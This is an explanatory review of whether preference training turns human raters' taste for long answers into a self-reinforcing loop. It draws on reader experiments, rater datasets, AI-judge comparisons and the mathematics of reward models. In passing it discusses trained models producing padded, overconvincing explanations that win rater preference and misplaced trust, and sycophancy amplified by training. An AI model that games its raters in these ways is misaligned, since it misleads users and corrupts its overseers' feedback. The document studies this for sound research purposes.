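# Does preference training turn readers' bias towards long answers into a self-reinforcing loop?

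## The claimed loop and how preference training works

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Developers adjust language models partly through preference training, which moves a model towards answers that human or AI raters chose over alternatives. If raters favour long answers, the trained model may write longer ones. The claimed loop adds that long answers may look more reliable than they are, so that people trust them too much, and that this misplaced trust may then influence the next round of ratings. Existing experiments on readers and studies of raters and of training each cover only part of this claim, so its parts need to be stated separately.

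A physics question makes the problem concrete. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a 0.5 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. Which property do both carts have in equal measure immediately afterwards: (A) velocity, (B) kinetic energy, (C) mass or (D) linear momentum? Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this question with the model GPT-3.5, which got it right. Suppose that another model gets it wrong, in 30 words:

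> The answer is D, linear momentum. Collisions conserve momentum, so once the carts stick together, both must have the same momentum.

Or in 120:

> The answer is D, linear momentum. The carts stick together, so the collision is inelastic and turns some kinetic energy into heat and sound, which rules out option B. The impact does not change the carts' masses of 1.5 kg and 0.5 kg, which rules out option C. Every collision conserves total linear momentum as long as no outside force acts. The moving cart shares its momentum with the cart that was at rest. Because the total stays the same and the carts move as one, each must carry the same momentum as the other.

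The right answer is A. The carts move together, so they have the same velocity, and the heavier one has three times the momentum of the lighter one. Both texts go from a true statement (the total momentum stays constant) to a false one (the carts have equal shares of it). The extra 90 words in the longer text don't correct this error.

Suppose a reader and a rater both know little mechanics. The reader has to decide whether to believe the answer, while the rater sees both versions and has to pick the better one. As far as correctness goes, length should make no difference to either of them. But trusting a text and choosing it are different acts, usually by different people, so evidence about which version readers trust does not establish which one raters pick, or vice versa.

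### From pairs of answers to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The training that follows is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three kinds of work: using example answers to teach the model to follow instructions, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *WildTrace* (2026) similarly describes current practice as a combination of methods. Preference training is therefore one of the influences on how long a model's answers are.

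The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, an early model of this type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair used in training consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. It doesn't record why the rater preferred the chosen answer, which may have been more accurate, more polite or longer.

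To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden number, the reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

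This is a logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that a rater picks A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the model assumes that only differences in reward count and that preferences are consistent, so that someone who favours A over B and B over C will tend to favour A over C. They add that real raters violate both assumptions.

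The hidden rewards are unknown, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They typically start from a copy of the language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number. Then they adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

across all pairs. The finished reward model can score answers that no rater has ever seen.

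In the last stage the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this point. It writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Left alone, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

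average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues write that the term keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The number β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty applies to any departure from the starting model, useful or not, so it does not target length specifically.

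This objective has an exact solution, which shows how a mild taste could turn into a strong habit. In the solution, the odds that the policy writes answer A rather than B are

(odds under the starting model) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the long answer a reward about 0.41 higher than the short one. If the starting model writes the two equally often, the trained policy writes the long answer 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters' preference. Although the raters' bias is unchanged, the share rises to 69% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.1.

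The arithmetic is idealized. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a parallel case, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user believes, and likewise assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, neither of which a real training run has. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes that analysis as showing that the direction of change depends on the covariance between the trait and the learned reward among the starting model's own answers. Applied to length, this means that answers should begin to grow if the starting model's longer answers tend to score higher. They may score higher because they are more complete, even without a preference for length itself.

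Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective's exact solution lets them express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so they can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model.

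Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can keep repeating the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy's answers, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. In their own project, most comparisons still came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. If there is a self-reinforcing loop, it could arise from repeating the cycle.

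### Calibration and discrimination

Reader confidence is the probability a reader gives to an answer being correct. Two ways to judge it are calibration and discrimination. A reader is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers they give a probability of 80% are correct. A reader discriminates well if they give more confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A result of zero means perfect calibration. They measure discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer received more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance (if ties count as half) and 1 is perfect.

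Suppose three readers each see the same ten answers, of which six are correct.

| Reader | Confidence in the six correct answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 95% | 75% | 0.33 | 1 |

Anna's overall confidence is exactly right, but she cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Carla separates them perfectly but has the worst calibration, because she gives 75% to four wrong answers. Ben is too confident and cannot tell good answers from bad ones either. If longer text made Anna like Ben, it would raise her confidence by 30 points without helping her judge which answers to believe. The claim depends on longer text having this kind of effect.

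A rise in confidence can be justified, though. A reader whose confidence in these ten answers rose from 30% to 60% would have come closer to the truth. Confidence is misplaced only when it exceeds the answer's chance of being correct, so an experiment has to measure accuracy as well as confidence.

### The five links

With these terms in place, the claim breaks down into five links:

1. Length raises reader confidence without raising accuracy.
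2. Raters choose longer answers for that reason.
3. Training amplifies the preference.
4. The trained model's longer answers raise misplaced confidence.
5. That confidence shapes the next round of ratings.

Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize something close to the middle of this chain. They argue that people like detailed and generally longer explanations, so a model trained on people's choices may produce explanations that are too convincing. They also suggest another possibility, that a model already committed to an answer may continue with text that fits it, and so sound confident even without the influence of raters.

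Links 1 to 4 describe one-way amplification. People's existing bias enters the data, grows in training and leads the model to give them longer answers. Their bias need not change. A loop also requires link 5, in which the model's answers alter the judgements used to train its successor. If raters' taste is fixed, a developer can estimate it once and correct for it, but the developer would have to remeasure a taste that shifts with each new model.

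The first link is the easiest to test. Researchers can show readers the same answer at different lengths and ask how likely it is to be correct. The link gains support if longer versions make readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It fails if confidence does not change, or if it rises mainly for correct answers, which would mean the added text was informative.

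Link 2 requires evidence that raters pick long answers because they have more confidence in them. A preference for length alone doesn't show this. As Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go*, length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, since a longer answer can tell the reader more. A test would need pairs of answers that match in content and correctness, and a measure of how far each rater believes each answer. A sharper test would tell some of the raters which answers are correct. If their preference for length then shrinks, misplaced confidence was probably driving it. If it stays the same, the raters may well have a length bias, but confidence doesn't cause it, so link 2 fails even though answers may go on getting longer.

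Testing link 3 requires comparing the raters' taste with the policy's behaviour, as in the calculation with 60% and 98% above. Growth in length relative to the starting model is a first sign. Better evidence would be that the growth disappears when developers remove length from the reward and change nothing else. If the growth persisted, that would point to some other cause.

One can test link 4 by giving new readers answers from the starting model and the trained model, then comparing the readers' confidence with each model's accuracy. The link holds if confidence exceeds accuracy by more after training than before, and fails if accuracy keeps pace with confidence. A positive result would not show that length was responsible, because preference training also changes tone and formatting. Shortening the trained model's answers to the starting model's length, while keeping their content, would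 help separate the effect of length from the effects of tone and formatting.

Link 5 is the hardest to test, partly because readers and raters are usually different people. The contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT were not the customers who had written most of the prompts. Readers' confidence can affect the ratings only if raters have used such models themselves or developers collect ratings from ordinary users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal way to describe this influence. Standard methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but in this framework the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs, which the AI system's actions can change. Only link 5 requires such a change; links 1 to 4 work even if the person's state of mind stays fixed.

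Growth in length over several rounds therefore does not establish link 5, because raters with an unchanging taste for longer answers could produce the same growth by applying that taste to each new policy. Evidence for link 5 would have to show that the raters themselves changed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) offers a useful design, although its task had nothing to do with answer length. One group of people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, the researchers trained an AI system on those judgements, and a new group then worked alongside the system. On every trial, the new participants gave their own judgement before they saw the system's, so the researchers could observe whether the participants themselves had changed. The researchers also ran a version with people in place of the AI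 system.

A version for length would randomly assign raters to read long or short answers from the trained model, then have everyone rate the same pairs. Link 5 would have support if those who had read the long answers now chose length more often and also trusted long answers more, but not if the two groups chose alike. Raters might also grow tired of length, and the feedback would then work against the bias. To test the complete loop, researchers would also need to train a new model on the changed ratings and see whether its answers are longer still.

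Even then, whether the taste for length kept growing would depend on the size of the effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-amplifying from self-diminishing loops in a mathematical model of beliefs that pass back and forth between one AI system and many people. In the model, feedback locks the group into a false belief only if the number of people, multiplied by the weight the system gives to each person and the weight each person gives to the system, exceeds 1. Answer length has no such formula yet, but the same logic applies. Suppose raters' taste for length rises by one point in one round, and this rise, through longer answers and misplaced confidence, adds half a point in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on. The total rise approaches two points. If each rise instead caused another 1.2 times as large, the taste would keep growing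 until something outside the loop stopped it.

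## An experiment on readers: longer explanations and confidence in the answer

Steyvers and colleagues tested the first link directly in experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Explanations of different lengths were shown to 179 people, while the other 122 saw the model's default explanations as a baseline.

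### How the researchers varied length

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test whose questions range from high-school to professional level. A third, GPT-4o-mini, answered trivia questions, usually in a word or two. The paper calls it GPT-4o, which is the name of a larger model.

The researchers first measured each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

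The researchers then chose questions that covered the range from low to high internal confidence, 350 for each of the two multiple-choice models and 336 for the trivia model. This made the trivia set harder than a random sample. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 chosen. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, and PaLM2 answered 50%. Each participant judged 40 answers.

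In the experiment on length, the researchers fixed the model's answer and then had the model explain it in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in words or numbers, and the levels here were "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The prompt for long explanations gave no instruction about length, so these explanations were roughly as long as the models' usual ones. The prompt for short explanations asked for as few words as possible. The third kind was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no reasons.

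GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The medians were 64 and 24 words for PaLM2, and 95 and 24 for GPT-4o-mini. The bare statements had a median of 9 words.

No participant saw the same question twice. Across participants, the researchers showed each question about equally often in each of its nine versions, so an easy question could not make one length look better than another. Because the answer was the same in all nine versions, a longer explanation could not make it more accurate.

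### More confidence, no better judgement

Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations, which means that the data were 25 times as probable if the two lengths differ in their effect on confidence as if they don't. Someone who had thought a difference and no difference equally likely should now think a difference about 96% likely. For short explanations against bare statements, the Bayes factor was above 100.

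A Bayes factor depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so we can't work out from either figure how many points of confidence the extra words added. But the same people took part in both comparisons, so the larger factor for the second comparison suggests that the first 15 to 25 words of reasoning raised readers' confidence more reliably than the next 40 to 80 did. Whether an answer has an explanation at all may therefore affect confidence more than how long the explanation is.

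Stated confidence had a more reliable effect than length. Each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" raised readers' confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 for each of the three models separately, whereas the figures for length come from all three combined.

The extra confidence did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, both only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if length does not affect readers' ability to tell right from wrong answers than if it does. The researchers consider this moderate evidence of no effect, though a small effect in either direction remains possible.

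Both AUCs are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use. The experiment added "I am sure" or "I am not sure" to answers regardless of whether they were right, which must have misled some readers. With default explanations, readers reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, still far below the 0.75 to 0.78 that the models' internal confidence achieved on the same questions.

The added confidence was probably misplaced for most of the multiple-choice questions. Readers of default explanations were already too confident about them, with calibration errors of 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM2, so raising their confidence further would have made their calibration worse. The error was smaller for the trivia questions, at 0.17. Readers who saw "I am not sure" may have started out too doubtful, in which case a longer explanation could have improved their calibration.

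Whether readers are overconfident also depends on how accurate the model is. A reader who is 80% confident in every answer is badly overconfident about a model that is right half the time, but slightly underconfident about one that is right 90% of the time. Current models do far better on questions like these than GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 did. Longer explanations may well raise readers' confidence just as much today, but that confidence would more often be justified, at least until people ask questions that are hard for the newer models too.

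### Words or reasons?

The long explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. On the cart question, for example, GPT-3.5's long "I am sure" version correctly relied on the conservation of momentum, and added that carts with different masses cannot have equal momentum or kinetic energy. Its short "I am sure" version stated that collisions conserve velocity, which is false. Its short "I am not sure" version ended by giving D as the correct answer. Readers had good reason to trust the long version more than either short one.

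If the long explanations had generally been more informative, though, they should have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the text at a shallow level and used simple cues such as its length. They compare this with findings that longer peer reviews seem more persuasive and informative even when they contain the same information.

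Readers' confidence may instead rise with the number of arguments, which also increases the word count. A model can produce extra reasons for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot check the reasons may simply count them. Researchers could test this by padding short explanations with words that add no argument, or by compressing long ones without dropping any. Cutting padding would help if the extra words themselves raise confidence, but if the number of arguments does, a concise list of bad reasons would be as misleading as a wordy one.

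Most of the participants could not check the reasons. After judging each of the model's multiple-choice answers, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same as the model's (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM2). When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors in it (AUC 0.60, against 0.58 for the others). But the researchers measured expertise only by asking people to estimate their own. A physics teacher, for example, would presumably have noticed that the short version was wrong about velocity.

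So the experiments support the first link for readers who lack the knowledge to check an answer, but they don't show that experts react the same way.

### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

In the experiment on length, stated confidence was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the two matched, by keeping only the existing ratings of explanations whose wording fit the internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of explanations that said "I am not sure" if the internal confidence was at most 0.65, "I am somewhat sure" if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "I am sure" if it was higher. They used slightly different thresholds for the other two models.

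The table compares readers of default explanations with readers in this simulation. The last column gives the same measures for the model's internal confidence, the standard the researchers wanted readers to approach.

| Model | Measure | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.104 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
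| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Calibration error | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AUC | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

For GPT-3.5, the rule closed about 70% of the gap in calibration between readers and model, and 65% of the gap in discrimination. For PaLM2, it closed roughly half of the calibration gap and a third of the discrimination gap. For GPT-4o-mini, it made readers better calibrated than the model's internal confidence and halved the discrimination gap.

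These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement. But the exact thresholds don't seem to matter much. Averaged over all the settings they tried for GPT-3.5, readers had a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both better than with the default explanations.

Length also complicates the comparison. The readers in the first column all saw default explanations, but the simulation mixed long explanations with short ones and bare statements. Since shorter text lowers confidence, and readers of the default multiple-choice explanations were overconfident, brevity could have caused some of the improvement in calibration. A further experiment with 81 people makes it unlikely that brevity was the main cause. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their default explanations at each level of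 stated confidence, without deliberately varying the length. In the cart example, the rewritten versions kept nearly all of the original text. With matched wording, calibration errors were 0.158 for GPT-3.5 and 0.195 for PaLM2, and the AUCs were 0.678 and 0.689, so the improvement was about as large as before.

As a remedy, the rule differs from the brevity settings in some products because it doesn't restrict length. It gives readers a more useful cue than length, and they use it. But it requires access to the model's internal confidence, and in this form it takes two prompts, one to get the answer and the confidence and another to write an explanation that matches that confidence.

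The rule did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could better recognize when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves. Such a warning would be more useful outside a quiz, where a reader who doubts an answer can look it up or ask someone.

### Later experiments with readers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people caught errors most often in explanations of medium length. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a test of critical thinking, each with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5. Eight explanations were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning intact and planted a wrong conclusion at the end. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. If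 length simply built trust, they should have caught the most errors in short explanations and the fewest in long ones. They accepted correct explanations 71% to 81% of the time, with little difference between the lengths.

This is weak evidence for an ideal medium length. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 13% to 42% for short explanations, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. Each question also came with only one explanation, and Friedman and colleagues sorted these into three bands by length afterwards. There were only seven wrong explanations, an average of just over two per band, so one unusually obvious error in the medium band could have produced much of the difference. The explanations also covered a narrow range of lengths, from 42 to 150 words.

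In the explanations with errors, the conclusion also contradicted the reasoning before it, and some participants remarked on the sudden switch at the end. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models had to justify an answer they had already given, right or wrong, so readers usually had no such contradiction to notice.

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study of fluency by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The university describes the difference as one of style and does not mention length. Curt answers tend to be shorter, but also less polished and less friendly, so the result is compatible with the first link but does not test it.

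*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared types of explanation in a larger experiment. The researchers gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person saw eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produces while it works on a problem, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations written after the answer, with arguments for the answer in one group and on both sides in the other.

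| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Both kinds of text raised the acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, and traces left it unchanged. Readers who saw either kind of text were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer, which differs from what Steyvers and colleagues found for length.

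Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 14 points is roughly twice its standard error, and a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The uncertainty is probably greater than this suggests, because each person made several judgements. One-sided arguments also had little benefit when readers most needed help. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw such arguments judged 51% of the answers correctly, hardly better than guessing.

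Two of this experiment's comparisons are relevant to length, although it was not designed to vary length. The trace and its summary present the same reasoning, but the summary had to stay under 250 words and the trace could be much longer. People who saw the full trace accepted right answers 9 percentage points more often and wrong answers 3 points more often. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if length builds trust, but they are small enough to be due to chance. They could also come from the checks and second thoughts that a trace contains and a summary may leave out.

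The other comparison goes against a simple effect of length. The prompt for two-sided explanations allowed 250 words for each side, twice as many as for the one-sided kind. People who saw both sides accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 58% for people who saw one side. This difference, too, is only about one and a half times its standard error. If it is real, a longer text can lower misplaced confidence when the extra words give readers reasons to doubt the answer.

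## What raters choose: answer length in human preference data

Raters, unlike the readers in these experiments, may pick the longer of two answers without finding it more believable. So how strongly raters favour length is a separate question from whether they do so because they take length as a sign of competence.

### OpenAI's summarization study

Before OpenAI built InstructGPT, its paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, the researchers used only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models still learned to write longer summaries than people had written, because raters preferred longer ones.

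To estimate how much of the models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices. In symbols:

log odds of choosing A over B = s(A) − s(B) + γ × log(length of A / length of B)

Here s is a score for whoever wrote the summary (one of the models or a person), and γ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the difference in scores.

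Raters preferred the largest trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after controlling for length. Length explained about a third of this model's advantage over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

The adjustment may remove too much, however, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. In a test on news articles, raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 points out of 7, and the news site's own highlights 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68, which removes about 80% of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues then read a sample of 143 judgements to see whether the raters had made a mistake. In 20 of them, raters had preferred the opening sentences by at least 3 points, usually with good reason. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left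 out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Without these 20 cases, the gap would have shrunk by about 0.5 points, so bad highlights account for much of the same gap that adjusting for length removes.

Raters' taste for length may also depend on their instructions. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers asked raters to treat each summary's length as its budget and pick the summary that used its budget better. Length had no significant effect on the ratings. The project also capped summary length, so the instruction may not be the only reason.

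### How large the preference is

Raters' preference for longer replies is small in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected replies from the AI company Anthropic. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. They call this bias "consistent but modest". The dataset stores each reply with the conversation before it, so the averages may include that shared text. If they do, the replies themselves are shorter and the three-word difference is proportionally larger. The dataset also mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harmful replies, where a short refusal may be the best response, so the average could hide a stronger preference for length in ordinary requests.

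*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value in AI answers with how they rate them, found a clearer effect of length. After the researchers accounted for the prompt, the model and the position of the answer, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 points for a similar increase in lists and headings. The survey of what people value had not asked about length. The association was stronger for long prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, which would make sense if people value length more when there is more to say.

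*Peering Through Preferences* (2023), by contrast, found that the answers people preferred were not longer, on average, than the ones they rejected. The researchers suggest that earlier work found a bias towards long answers because its experimental set-up was different.

These studies use different measures, so their results can't be combined into one figure. They suggest that the preference for longer answers varies a good deal with the task. Even a modest preference could matter, since training can amplify it.

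### Where the preference levels off

People favour longer answers only up to a point. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, raters slightly favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

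Ratings of replies to patients show what may happen when some answers are short. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 laypeople how satisfied they were with replies from clinicians and from an AI model to 59 messages from electronic health records. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and a satisfaction score of 3.96 out of 5, while the clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and a score of 3.05.

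Satisfaction was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of length in clinicians' replies (p = 0.002), and 0.10 higher in AI replies, which could be chance (p = 0.16). The difference between the two figures could also be chance, so it doesn't prove that length matters less in AI replies. But a standard deviation of length was about 200 characters for clinicians and 390 for the AI. If satisfaction varied about equally in both groups, each extra character went with four to five times as much added satisfaction in a clinician's reply.

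This fits a preference that levels off, in which a second sentence adds more than a tenth sentence does. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that extreme brevity lowers satisfaction. But their result for internal medicine doesn't fit this pattern, because length had almost no association with satisfaction there, even though clinicians' replies were the shortest, at 146 characters on average. The researchers didn't vary length themselves, so the shorter replies may also have been less complete or less friendly.

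The same problem affects a much larger German survey, *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), in which 224 people saw two replies to one question from a health forum. A physiotherapist had written about 55 words of general advice, and ChatGPT about 290 words with numbered sections and specific exercises. People rated the AI reply higher for empathy and clarity, but the largest difference was in ratings of length, with 87% finding the AI reply's length more appropriate.

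Schulz and colleagues name length and structure as a confound, and say they cannot tell from their data whether the AI communicated better or simply wrote more. The AI's reply probably was more useful, since three other physiotherapists rated it as more accurate and much more comprehensive. But the survey used only one question and one pair of replies, so it can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the reply's length and layout.

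### AI judges and human raters

Developers often use AI judges in place of raters, and several comparisons suggest that these judges favour length more than people do. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human choices between long answers to questions and tested three AI judges on a sample. OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, picking the longer answer in 248 and the shorter one in 171. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the longer answer in 248 of its 432 disagreements. Meta's Llama 4 Scout did so in 232 of 431, which could be chance.

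About 70% of the "human choices" in this sample come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than from raters. Jahan and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier one. Forum voters may have less patience for long answers than paid raters. The split also depends on how often people chose the shorter answer, since a judge can err towards length only in those cases.

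In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of twelve AI judges favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, reports a length bias in people as well as in AI judges, at 12.9% and 17.3% respectively.

One experiment found hardly any difference. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed versions of its answers, then had people and GPT-4 compare each version with GPT-4's usual answer.

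| Version | People chose it over the usual answer | GPT-4 chose it over the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |

The detailed version did about 50 percentage points better than the concise one with both people and GPT-4. People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did. For both, going from the concise version to the usual one made a much larger difference than going from the usual version to the detailed one, which again suggests that the preference for longer answers levels off.

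If AI judges are more biased towards length overall, it may be partly because reading takes people time and effort, so they have reason to prefer a short answer when a long one adds little. It may also be because people are less consistent. A rater who picks at random half the time, and favours the longer answer in 60% of the other choices, would choose it only 55% of the time overall. A judge that applied the same preference every time would choose it 60% of the time.

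A third possibility is that reward models amplify the preference for length they learn from people. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to compare the versions. These raters preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit had made it longer and 76% when it had made it shorter. The largest reward model, trained on human choices, also scored the improved version higher 89% of the time when it was longer, but only 66% when it was shorter.

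AI judges may also fail to check what an answer claims. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that makes little use of the image can still notice which answer contains more detail, and so can a person who is unable to check the answers.

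Judges in other fields favour length too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on one test and up to 3 places higher on another, even among answers to the same question. The longer answers may have been better, so these figures are upper limits on the bias.

### Information or a sign of competence

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by their definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer one could not have predicted from the question.

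Researchers tested the effect of answer length with GPT-4 as the judge. An answer repeated three times, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. When they varied only how much the answers covered, the detailed ones did best and the concise ones worst.

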